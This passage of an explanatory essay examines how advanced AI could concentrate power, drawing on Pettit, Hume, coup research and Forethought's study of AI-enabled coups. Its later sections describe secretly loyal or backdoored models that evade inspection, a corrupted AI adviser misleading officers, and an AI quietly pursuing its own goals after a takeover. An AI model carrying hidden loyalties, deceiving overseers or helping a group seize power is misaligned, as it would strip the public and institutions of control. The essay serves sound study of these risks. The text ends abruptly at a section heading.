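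Stead and Hobbs mention authoritarian regimes as a familiar form of concentrated power. Pettit's account of the state helps clarify when an AI system is comparable to such a regime. He says a state can dominate its citizens through the power to stop them leaving, to single out individuals instead of treating like cases alike, or to choose its laws regardless of what citizens want. The usual protections against these powers are a right to leave, independent courts that enforce general rules, and elections backed by the freedom to protest.

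By this test, a chatbot with a billion users would become more like an authoritarian regime if people could no longer work, bank or travel without it, if its owner could cut off individual critics, and if nobody could overrule the owner. Its size alone would not be enough. The benefits official already has this kind of power over claimants who have no other income. But the legislature could still take that power away, which would be impossible under the extreme concentration that Stead and Hobbs describe.

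### Does unlikely interference matter?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, whose view Lazar compares with Pettit's, disagree with Pettit and hold that freedom depends on the risk of interference. They would say that the claimant has lost almost no freedom if the benefits official will almost certainly never abuse the power.

Pettit replies by distinguishing the possibility that someone will gain power over you from the possibility that someone who already has it will interfere with you. A tyrant might one day come to power in your country, and you should worry about that in proportion to its probability. If a master already owns you, you should worry about how likely he is to interfere, but you can also object to living under his power at all.

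Suppose two claimants each have a one in a hundred chance of losing next year's payment, one because a flood may destroy the agency's computers and the other because the official may turn against her. Only the second has a reason to flatter anyone. Pettit's theory explains why, but Carter and Kramer's side can explain it too. Flattery lowers her risk and criticising the official would sharply raise it, so she is not free to both criticise the official and keep her money. The two views differ only in the rare case where a master is so reliably kind that nothing the slave did could provoke him.

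The disagreement matters less in practice because unchecked powers usually outlast the people who first hold them. If each new official had a 5 percent chance of being willing to abuse the power, the chance that at least one of ten successive officials would be willing is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Someone who cares only about probable interference therefore has good reason to want checks on a lasting power. The objection is still a good reason not to treat every unchecked power as an emergency.

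### Can anyone be free of domination?

Simpson argues that Pettit's ideal is impossible. To be free from domination by the state, the people must be able to resist it together. But people who can join forces against a state can also join forces against any one of their neighbours. Every individual is therefore subject to domination by either the state or the people.

Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters, none of whom can restrain him alone, though any two could together. The slave does as he likes only because they allow it, so if one kind master makes a slave unfree, three should as well. Simpson then turns to an Indian village where a Dalit, a member of the group that the caste system ranks lowest, takes water from a well that upper castes also use. Even if every villager has sincerely rejected caste, they could still attack him together if they changed their minds, and Pettit's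 theory does not count their rejection of caste as protection.

Lovett and Pettit replied to Simpson in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, and Pettit has since refined the answer. On their account, a group has a power only if its members have a plan for using it and can expect one another to follow that plan. Drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't give them a joint power to attack cyclists, because they have no plan for doing so. Citizens have plans for voting governments out and challenging them in court, but none for persecuting a particular neighbour.

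This works well for drivers but less well for voters, who have often used elections to persecute minorities. Pettit relies on constitutional limits to prevent that. He grants that the people might overturn those limits, but says this should concern us only to the extent that it is probable. So even in Pettit's theory, likelihood matters a good deal when the threat comes from a crowd that has not yet formed.

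Simpson concludes that freedom also depends on citizens' virtue, because institutions can't remove every threat. Even if he is right, someone who could be harmed only if thousands of neighbours conspired is much safer than someone a single official could ruin by changing a rule.

### Does domination need an agent?

Pettit thinks that only an agent, whether a person or an organised group, can dominate. Dorothea Gädeke disagrees, and Sparks and Jayaram discuss her example of a gunman in a park who could overpower men and women alike. In a sexist society, the authorities would punish him for attacking a man but might not for attacking a woman. Gädeke concludes that the social order subjects the women to domination but not the men, whether or not a gunman ever turns up. Sparks and Jayaram concede that if she is right, replacing officials with machines brings no special gain in freedom. Software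 that applied the rules of a caste system perfectly would still subordinate the lower castes.

Pettit agrees that poverty and sexist norms matter, but he thinks they matter because they expose people to domination by particular husbands, employers or companies. Suppose every employer in a trade buys the same AI hiring software, and it rejects the same applicant everywhere, though no employer decided to shut her out of the trade. This is a structural risk on either view, but Pettit would look for someone, perhaps the software's maker, who could knowingly change the result at will, while Gädeke could locate the domination in the arrangement itself.

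If domination needs an agent, it matters whether an AI system could be one. Pettit defines an agent as a system that can reliably achieve a goal as circumstances change, guided by its representation of its surroundings. He applies this definition to people, councils and teams of lifeguards, and doesn't discuss AI. But the definition doesn't require consciousness, and AI agents that revise their plans as they work seem to fit it. To dominate people, such a system would also have to know that it had power over them.

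Lazar proposes that a system very likely has power over you if it can substantially affect you, could do otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already exercise power over their users. That is doubtful by his own standard, because their makers can retrain or withdraw them. A superintelligence that nobody could switch off would easily meet the standard. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that such a system would be a master even if it were friendly.

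## Why have rulers depended on other people, and could AI end that?

Human rulers have always needed other people's help to stay in power, which gives those people some power over them. One of the main arguments that AI could lead to domination is that it may end this dependence. For example, a superintelligence that nobody could switch off would not need anyone's help to stay in power.

In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume asked why the many let the few govern them so easily. He reasoned that because the governed are always the stronger side, their governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". An emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume thought that fear alone could not keep a ruler in power, because a tyrant can do little by his own strength. People fear him because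 they expect others to carry out his threats.

Dean Ball (2026), in *These Parchment Barriers*, applies Hume's remark to AI. He argues that states have always relied on soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the government and taxpayers to fund it all. If machines could do all three jobs, a state might no longer need the public's consent, and people could lose their influence even if elections continued as usual. Ball works at OpenAI, which published the essay on its blog, but he notes that the views are his own.

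Ball quotes Hume's phrase but adds "popular" before "opinion", which makes it more democratic than Hume meant. Hume's emperor needed the good opinion of his guards, and guards may not care about anyone else. In AD 193, according to the Roman historian Cassius Dio, the guard murdered one emperor and auctioned the throne to the next. A ruler's dependence on soldiers and officials protects the public only if they share some of the public's interests or scruples.

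### The argument step by step

1. A ruler can't govern alone. It takes soldiers and police to enforce decisions, officials to carry them out, and people who work and pay taxes to fund it all.
2. These people can refuse. Soldiers can hold their fire, officials can resign or talk to the press, and taxpayers can strike or hide their income.
3. Rulers know this, so they avoid orders that too many people would refuse, and they bargain with the groups they need.
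4. AI systems and robots may become able to do the work of all these people, and their makers could build them to obey.
5. A ruler with such machines would have no refusals to fear, so this limit on rulers would disappear.

Many historical examples support the first three steps. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years but had to recall it in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations caused a public outcry, and Nixon himself resigned the following August. A program that handled dismissals would have carried out Nixon's order immediately, with no resignations to cause an outcry.

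Leaders can be deterred from using force just by expecting their troops to refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, who were holding out in the Russian parliament. But according to the historian Danny Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), they called off their attack on the parliament because they were almost certain that their troops would not obey. The coup collapsed soon afterwards. The hardliners would not have had this doubt if they had commanded machines they trusted to obey.

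But dependence has often failed to restrain rulers. Hitler and Stalin needed millions of soldiers and officials, and got them through a mixture of belief, reward and terror. So the protection that AI may remove has worked only sometimes, and it has worked best in countries where soldiers and officials feel free to say no.

### Forty commanders

A ruler who needs many people to cooperate may well fail even if each one is very likely to obey. Suppose that a president who has lost an election can stay in office only if 40 military commanders all obey, and that each does so with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 obey is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent.

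If obedient machines replace 30 of the commanders, only ten people can still refuse, and the chance of success rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If a single AI model runs every unit, the president's success depends only on whether the designers built the model to obey or refuse him in such a case.

The numbers are invented, and small changes in them greatly affect the result. If each commander went along with probability 0.99, all 40 would do so about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 1.5 percent at 0.90. The army run by one model is not always the most dangerous, either. If there were only a 5 percent chance that its designers had made it obey the president, he would be less likely to succeed than with the 40 human commanders. But the outcome would then depend on one decision, which a few people could get wrong or deliberately corrupt.

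### Why soldiers don't decide separately

The calculation assumes that commanders decide independently, but real commanders consider what the others will do. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He also spent 300 hours interviewing people who had taken part in coups, and concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Officers don't want to end up on the losing side. They also dread a civil war, as Singh explained in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), and some told him they had backed the likely winner despite preferring the other side.

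This is why coup plotters rush to capture radio and television stations. Their most useful message is that they have already won, because officers who believe it will join them and make it true. Opponents of a coup can use broadcasts the same way. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh said in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook* that this broadcast defeated it.

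If Singh is right, having 40 commanders offers much less protection than the calculation suggests. Suppose they all watch the same broadcasts and all make the same choice. If each still has a 95 percent chance of going along, the chance that all 40 do is also 95 percent, rather than 13 percent. Replacing 30 of them with machines would hardly change that chance.

Machines would still matter, because their design would change what the remaining human commanders expect, and so whether they join a president's coup. Suppose each commander joins only if he thinks more than half of the army's 40 units will. If all 40 commanders are human, they may all stay loyal because nobody expects the others to join. If 30 units are machines known to obey the president, the other ten commanders can see that most of the army already supports him, and they all join. But if the machines are known to defend the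 constitution, the ten commanders can see that the coup will fail, and none joins.

A tenth of an army can carry out a coup if it seizes the right buildings and the rest believe that resistance is hopeless. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, discusses this idea from Singh's theory in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Davidson thinks the same would hold for machines if 10 percent were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Robots that merely refuse to join a coup may therefore not be enough to stop one.

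Orbach doubts Singh's conclusion that ideology and civilians hardly matter in coups, and seven of the eight attempts Singh examined most closely took place in Ghana. In July 1944, both the German conspirators and their opponents assumed that soldiers devoted to Hitler would not turn against him while he lived. Support for the coup fell away when news came that he had survived the conspirators' bomb. In Tokyo in February 1936, some senior generals were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered them to crush the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

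These cases fit Singh's theory better than they seem to, because loyalty to Hitler or the emperor also helped each officer predict what other officers would do. They show that shared beliefs can protect a government as well as bring one down. Singh finds that long-established democracies rarely if ever suffer a successful coup, although he says nobody knows exactly why. Davidson argues that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Machines would have no such tradition unless somebody built it into them, and a crowd can stop a tank only if the crew hesitates to drive over people.

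### Rulers who don't need taxpayers

Rulers also depend on people for money. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could end this dependence even if nobody attempts a coup. In their view, states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages gains from good schools, roads and courts because they make its citizens more productive. If AI did most of the work, government revenue would come from the companies that own the AI, and educating people would no longer increase it.

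Drago and Laine base The Intelligence Curse on the resource curse, the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up poorer or less free than they should be. Social scientists call a state that lives mainly on income from such resources, rather than on taxing its people's work, a "rentier state." As a rough test of whether AI is having the same effect, Drago and Laine would look at whether corporate taxes come to supply as large a share of government revenue as oil does in Norway, about 30 percent, or Saudi Arabia, 75 percent. In 2022, the average share from corporate taxes was 11.5 percent in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

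Some oil-rich autocracies still provide for their people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 to nine per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog argue that a credible threat of revolt pushed Oman's rulers to spend on their people. Drago and Laine accept this but expect AI-powered surveillance and drones to make revolts much easier to put down.

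Norway did well without any such threat, because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine take this as a reason to strengthen democratic institutions before AI replaces much human work, but they warn that few countries are as well governed as Norway.

### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

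The best-known statistical case for a political resource curse is *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), in which the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that oil and mineral wealth tended to make states less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He tested three explanations. Rulers may use oil money to keep taxes low and buy support, they may spend it on police and soldiers, or growth based on oil may fail to bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy. He found "at least limited support for all three effects".

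The low-tax explanation is the closest to Drago and Laine's argument and the most disputed. It generalises from early modern England and France, where kings who wanted money had to give parliaments a say. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led to demands for accountable government. Heavy taxes there had caused revolts but no pressure for democracy.

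Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used records going back to 1800 to test whether each country became less democratic as its own resource income grew. They found no general tendency of that kind, which challenged the whole theory. They compared each country with its own past because oil states may differ from other states in many ways unrelated to oil, so comparing the two groups can mislead.

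Andersen and Ross (2014) then reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They agree that there was no curse before the 1970s but find a strong one since about 1980. From then on, countries without much oil moved to democracy at more than twice the rate of oil producers. They attribute the change to governments nationalising their oil in the 1970s, because a handful of foreign companies had kept most of the profits until then. On this account, oil strengthens autocrats only when the money reaches them.

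Even that narrower claim is still disputed. Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the effect is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, and oil may even have helped some new democracies survive. Overall, oil income has probably helped some autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, but it hasn't made autocracy inevitable, and there is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies.

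### How far the comparison with oil carries over

If Andersen and Ross are right, who receives the profits from AI matters a great deal. Oil income freed rulers from depending on their citizens once the state owned the oil. Private companies own the leading American AI systems, so a government that lived on taxes from those companies might come to depend on them instead of on its people. Power would then be concentrated differently than in Saudi Arabia, and the government might be left weaker.

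Oil states have also still needed people for everything except money. The Shah of Iran had huge oil revenues, but strikes by oil workers almost stopped exports late in 1978, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol's explanation that the Shah had no independent social class behind him. If machines had pumped the oil and guarded the streets, neither the strikes nor the army's neutrality could have brought him down. The history of oil may understate the danger from AI, as Drago and Laine believe, but it can't confirm their prediction, because no state has ever been able to do without both workers and soldiers.

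Pensioners are harder for the theory to explain. They do little paid work and don't serve in the military, yet many rich democracies spend more on pensions than on education. They can vote, and politicians who neglect them lose elections. People who lost their jobs to AI could vote too, and their number would grow every year.

Ball would presumably answer that a vote has force only if somebody will remove a president who ignores the result, and that this has always depended on officials and soldiers. That is persuasive once a ruler commands obedient machines, but less so before then, when voters could still decide who controls the machines and who shares in the profits. The argument about soldiers is therefore stronger than the one about taxes. People would have less bargaining power if rulers no longer needed them as taxpayers, but their votes could become unenforceable if rulers no longer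 needed soldiers who might refuse orders.

### Whom would rulers still need?

A ruler with an automated army would still depend on other people. AI runs on specialised chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Data centres need electricity, repairs and engineers. A ruler would also want allies among generals, company heads and party leaders, at least while gaining power.

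These people could refuse, but their refusal would protect the public less than a mutiny does. Soldiers who won't fire stop a massacre at once, while a ruler cut off from new chips could go on using the old ones for years. A few hundred engineers are also easier to bribe, threaten or watch than a whole army. Like Hume's guards, they might demand a share of power only for themselves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with two colleagues, adds that a ruler could eventually replace even loyal supporters with machines.

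For rulers outside the United States and China, dependence on foreign suppliers may be a stronger check. A dictator whose AI runs on imported chips or in foreign data centres has to keep the supplying country's government content. This limits what the dictator can do, but it lets a foreign government set the limits, and his subjects can't vote that government out either.

### Have machines begun to replace soldiers?

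In 2026, no army can do without soldiers, but the war in Ukraine shows how quickly a state may look for substitutes when people are unwilling to serve. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that 200,000 troops have left their posts without permission and that two million men are avoiding mobilisation, according to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Late in 2025, armed ground robots held Ukrainian front-line positions for 45 days in a row. People steered them from a safe distance and reloaded them every 48 hours. Fedorov wants drones to become fully autonomous eventually.

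Ukraine has an obvious reason for this, since it is defending itself against invasion and its drone crews are dying in large numbers. But the example still supports the fourth step of the argument, since a government is turning to machines partly because it can't find enough willing people. A remote-controlled robot keeps its operator out of danger, but the operator can still refuse to fire.

That choice disappears when a weapon picks its own targets, and armies are moving toward such weapons. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that some drones in Ukraine already choose targets when Russian jamming cuts off their operators, and that British officials are considering ending the rule that a human must always choose. The Pentagon is revising its policy on such weapons. In November, the United States and Russia looked set to oppose talks on a binding treaty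 to limit them, according to Le Poidevin's *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

Robots that could police a city are much further off. In May, the American company Foundation released a video of its humanlike Phantom robot loading a mortar. The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon* describes the robot's movements as gingerly. A drone that can destroy a tank can't search a house, arrest a strike leader or guard a prison. A ruler who wanted to control a hostile population would still need many thousands of people willing to do those things.

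Forethought answers that even partial automation may be dangerous, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. But those battalions won because everyone else stood aside, and the new ruler then needed the rest of the country to go back to work. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because so many people were unhappy with it. A small robot force might be enough to seize a capital long before machines could run a country.

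### Could the machines refuse?

The fourth step also assumes that machines would obey, but their designers could build them to refuse some orders. Many armies teach soldiers to refuse plainly unlawful orders. A machine with the same rule might apply it more reliably than a frightened conscript whose family a ruler could threaten. If all these machines refused to help overturn an election, automation would make a coup harder than it is today.

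Forethought doubts that this will happen by default. A president is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, so a request for robots that follow presidential orders would sound reasonable. In one Forethought scenario, designers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first. In a constitutional crisis, courts and politicians may disagree about what the law requires, and a robot might lack the knowledge to settle the question. Generals may also be reluctant to buy a weapon that could misread a situation in battle and refuse an order.

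Soldiers may refuse orders because of consciences formed in families, schools and churches that the army doesn't control, and no order can change the minds of 40 commanders overnight. That independence is hard to build into machines, because a software update could change every robot in an army at once. A rule that makes machines refuse unlawful orders is therefore only as secure as the controls on who may rewrite it.

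## How could a small group use AI to seize power?

The people best placed to change the rules a powerful AI system follows already run a government, an army or an AI company. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes how such people might use AI to take over a country. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI instead of human supporters. The researchers don't estimate how many leaders would want to attempt one. They think the most likely plotter starts out wanting only somewhat more power, and may sincerely believe that holding back would lead to a catastrophe.

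### What the analysis assumes

The study is about AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025. It assumes systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people, running public administration and breaking into computers, along with robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers.

It also assumes that such AI would be plentiful. One estimate it uses is that the largest AI company could have enough chips by 2030 to perform about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million (10²³/10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³/10¹³) copies of a human-level worker. This estimate is very rough, but even the low figure would give one company a huge workforce that doesn't need sleep and won't resign.

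The argument holds even if several companies have such AI, though the authors think the danger is much greater if only one does. They think the argument also applies to autocracies, where a ruler could use AI to remove any remaining checks on their power.

### Three risk factors

The first risk factor is singular loyalty, where an AI system is openly designed to obey one person or small group above law and institutions. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because courts, journalists and officials would press for systems that obey the law. But even leaders who aren't thinking of a coup have everyday reasons to want obedient systems. In one scenario, a company trains an AI system that does engineering work to follow any lawful instruction. Some staff want ethical limits as well, but managers refuse because the limits would slow the work. The system will then carry out harmful instructions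 as long as they are legal. A war or other emergency would make it easier to skip such safeguards.

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than those it appears to serve. Researchers have already trained models that behave well until a certain cue appears and then act differently. According to Forethought, such deception was still basic and easy to discover in early 2025, and producing it took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Forethought worries about a later stage, when AI does most of the work of building new AI. A disloyal system could then pass its loyalty to its successors, and the army might eventually buy one of them. Nobody knows whether inspectors could detect this, because they might have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting or see too little of how it trained its models.

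Exclusive access to the most powerful systems is dangerous even if no army or ministry has adopted AI. Forethought expects fewer companies to keep up as costs rise, and thinks a government might merge the remaining ones for security. A small lead could also grow quickly once AI improves itself. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the four months after companies fully automate AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years did before. If that happened, a rival four months behind would trail by the gap between GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay on topic, and ChatGPT.

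The leading company would probably withhold its most dangerous systems from the public and most employees, but its chief executive could insist on using them, and so could a president who cited national security. Once AI did the company's research, few other people would need access.

### How the risk factors reinforce each other

An executive with AI systems that do research and openly obey only him can order them to build secret loyalties into later systems, without asking any human colleague. A president with exclusive access to a superhuman AI adviser could ask it how to get the army to accept robots that obey him. Secretly loyal systems would in turn widen the gap in access to capable AI, because they could do their best work for the person they secretly serve and give everyone else slightly worse advice.

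Forethought combines all three in a story set in 2030. The US government merges its AI development into one project under a Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. His AI adviser, which nobody else can consult, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The military tests them but misses the secret loyalty, because nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect it. When the president escalates a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

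Reeves never sets out to become a dictator, which makes the story more believable. The least believable part is that the military is willing to buy all its AI from one project that nobody can inspect. If there had been a second project of similar strength, outsiders would have had a much better chance of catching him before any robots reached the army.

### Who could attempt it?

Each of the three likely plotters has something that the others lack.

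| | Head of government | Military officers | Leaders of an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already control | Officials, and often the armed forces, by law | Troops, weapons and communications | The most capable AI systems |
| Lack | Control over how companies train AI | Authority to govern, and AI expertise | Armed force and public authority |
| Could gain from AI | Officials and soldiers who never refuse | Force that needs few willing troops | Hidden influence over other institutions, or enormous wealth |
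| Main obstacles | Courts, legislators, voters and reluctant officials | Loyalty to the constitution, and doubt about what other units will do | Employees, inspectors, rival companies and the state |

A head of government can do much of this openly. Davidson told AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, that a president could cite their authority as commander-in-chief and argue that weapons have never checked whether an order was lawful. Davidson thinks an army of robots loyal to the president would violate the intent of the American constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids one, because its drafters didn't have such armies in mind. A president who won that argument would not need secretly loyal AI systems or a brilliant AI strategist.

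Company leaders have the best AI from the start, but they would have to hide what they were doing. Somebody might invent a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy of an old model and expose the plot. Davidson also doubts that a chatbot, however capable, would directly control an army's weapons. Hundreds of specialised systems would do that, and contractors and military security staff would check their designs. He thinks a company might not know in advance whether its hidden influence would survive all this.

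A foreign spy or hacker who holds none of these positions might change an AI system's loyalties by impersonating a trusted executive, without the company's leaders knowing. Limiting control of the system to a few trustworthy people is therefore still risky, because an intruder has fewer people to deceive.

### A military coup

Forethought gives examples of coups that succeeded with few troops. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Its example of Gabon, where about 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba in the 1960s, is less convincing because French troops restored him within days.

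AI might help officers seize power long before robots replace soldiers. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the military relies on the same AI adviser. A few senior officers corrupt it so that it tells everyone the coup already has broad support, and they take the main government buildings without resistance. In Singh's account of coups, plotters use captured radio stations for the same purpose, but an AI adviser could work faster. The scenario fails if different units use different advisers, or if officers telephone one another.

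### Dismantling the checks from within

Hugo Chávez of Venezuela tried both a military coup and a takeover from elected office. The coup, which he led as an army officer in 1992, failed, and he went to prison. He won the presidency in the 1998 election, replaced the constitution, and later enlarged the Supreme Court and filled it with supporters. By 2020, under his successor, most observers regarded Venezuela as authoritarian. Political scientists call a takeover by a sitting leader an executive coup or self-coup, though democracy may not end at any single moment.

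Davidson considers the weakening of courts and legislatures by elected governments a more worrying precedent for rich democracies than military coups, because several governments have done this in recent decades while their armies have not seized power. AI could make the process easier even without a robot army. Governments have many legal powers that they use sparingly because they lack staff. With cheap AI officials, a president could legally have every opponent's taxes, permits and past statements examined for an offence. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* likewise predicts that leaders will use better surveillance and law enforcement to subdue their opponents.

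A gradual takeover gives opponents time to respond. Poland's government spent eight years bringing courts and public broadcasting under its influence, and voters still removed it in 2023. But there may be no obvious moment to resist, because each step can look like ordinary politics. An AI system trained to refuse to help with a coup might not recognise one carried out through many instructions that are each lawful.

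### A company that outgrows the state

Companies have helped to overthrow governments, usually in countries much poorer than their own. In 1911 the American banana trader Samuel Zemurray backed an armed expedition that brought down the president of Honduras. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power. He said this was because a manufacturer would need soldiers to use the weapons and would have to conspire with all the army's other suppliers. If one company's AI designed and operated most of a country's weapons, neither obstacle would remain.

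A company might also become more powerful than its government without any violence. Forethought mentions this possibility but doesn't analyse it in detail. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI could reinvest its profits and keep growing faster than everyone else, until it owned most of a country's resources.

No company yet earns 1 percent of world output, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Suppose one reached 1 percent and then doubled its output every year, while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent. It would match the rest of the world's output in about seven years. If it grew by 20 percent a year, it would need about 30 years, which is plenty of time for governments to tax it, regulate it or break it up.

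Competition law can be slow compared with a fast-growing company. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. A company that doubled every year would have grown about 30-fold in that time. American law also allows monopolies and forbids only certain ways of getting or keeping one. People could end up as dependent on such a company's owners as they would be on the leaders of a coup, even if the company broke no laws and overthrew nobody.

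Of the three routes, a military coup has the longest history and would be the easiest to recognise, but established democracies are well protected against it as long as human soldiers do the fighting. A company outgrowing the state has the least precedent and would need the most capable AI. An elected leader dismantling the checks on their power would need the least new technology, because AI would only have to strengthen a method that already works.

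### Where the assumptions stand in late 2026

AI agents do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies, but none of those companies has replaced its human researchers, so an executive still can't redesign a major system without many people being in a position to notice. Armies also still need soldiers. The full danger that Forethought describes has therefore not arrived, though AI is much closer to replacing human researchers than it was in April 2025.

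The companies also have stronger models than the ones they release. A Forethought study from April 2025 gave two early examples. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first three months of 2024 and released it in June, and OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 but had not released it when the study appeared. A delay of a few months matters little when progress is slow, but it could matter a great deal if AI research sped up as Davidson thinks possible.

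The gap now also depends on how much computing power a group can use on a task, as well as on who has the newest model. James Tillman described this second source of advantage in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026. Early reasoning models did better when they could work longer on a problem, but only up to about the amount of work they had practised in training. Some newer models keep improving well beyond that point. Tillman thinks developers began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. If it works well, a company might find it worthwhile to use 100 or even 10,000 times as much computing power on one important task as it used on any training task.

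Two people could then use the same public model and get very different results, because one of them owns a data centre and can run it with far more computing power. A company could release its best model on the day it finished training and still keep the greatest abilities for itself. Tillman adds that outsiders mostly cannot see this happening, and that it makes dangerous abilities much harder to rule out. An inspector who can run the model for only an hour may miss abilities that appear when it runs for a month.

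In April 2025, no law required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. Later that year, California passed a law requiring large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But the law defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage, so the summaries need not cover whether a model could help someone take power.

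### Would anyone stop them?

Governments have police and armies, so for now a company probably couldn't defy one for long. This would be less certain if officials and soldiers came to depend on the company's AI systems, because a government can't easily shut down a supplier whose systems run government offices. This reasoning also applies only to companies. A president who took over a dangerous AI company by force would control both its systems and the army.

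Employees might expose a plot. Davidson agrees that a company could not tell its whole staff about a coup and expect them to keep quiet. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, pointed out that researchers often move between companies and take some of what they know with them. But building a secret loyalty into a model might require only the few people who shape its behaviour and perhaps those who test it, and automation would reduce that number further. If a president openly demands obedient systems, there is no secret to leak. Officials could still resign in protest, but in Forethought's scenario the president replaces them with AI.

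Rival companies are a stronger protection, at least against hidden loyalties. Davidson thinks even two independent companies would provide much of the benefit, since each could use its AI to inspect the other's, and an army could buy from both. This works only if neither company gets far ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* concludes that a leading project's power over everyone else would depend on how fast AI improved, how long the improvement lasted and how far the project could manage without outside suppliers, none of which is yet known.

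Rivals with equally good AI offer less protection against a president because, as Davidson told Filan, the government owns the army's robots and decides what software they run. Opponents might have an AI that gave excellent legal and political advice, but they could not install it in those robots.

### Could a plotter trust the AI?

Filan hoped that a plotter would be afraid of the AI. A company that trained a system to hide its loyalty from everyone else would have shown that such systems can deceive, and the system might be deceiving the company too. Filan imagined an executive who was 95 percent sure of the AI's loyalty. The heads of AI companies already live well, so a one in 20 chance of handing the world to a hostile AI seems too big a risk for them to take.

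Davidson replied that being able to deceive is different from wanting to. A company could teach a system to pass outsiders' tests while keeping better tests that the system had never practised. He also thinks people will be able to hide a loyalty in an AI system before AI can hide its own goals, because a large research effort can prepare a system for tests it could not pass unaided. And a company that had already judged a model safe enough to sell might see little extra risk in making it loyal to its chief executive.

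Davidson conceded part of the point. A plotter would need to put the AI into armies and ministries faster than rivals did, and anyone who seriously feared losing control of it would hesitate to do that. So the objection is strongest for a cautious plotter who knows how unreliable AI can be. Davidson expects companies to spread their systems widely anyway, because he doubts they will worry enough about losing control.

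An overconfident plotter could overthrow a government with an AI that was pursuing its own goals rather than his. He might not find out for years, because the AI could leave him in office as long as it needed a human to deal with foreign governments.

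## Could power concentrate without anyone seizing it?

In every scenario in Forethought's study of coups, someone tries to seize power, and others might catch them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. A company replaces staff with AI because it is cheaper, a ministry does so because it is faster, and a lonely man talks to a chatbot because it is patient. Each decision may be sensible, but people could slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, a process the paper calls gradual disempowerment.

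### Why institutions serve people

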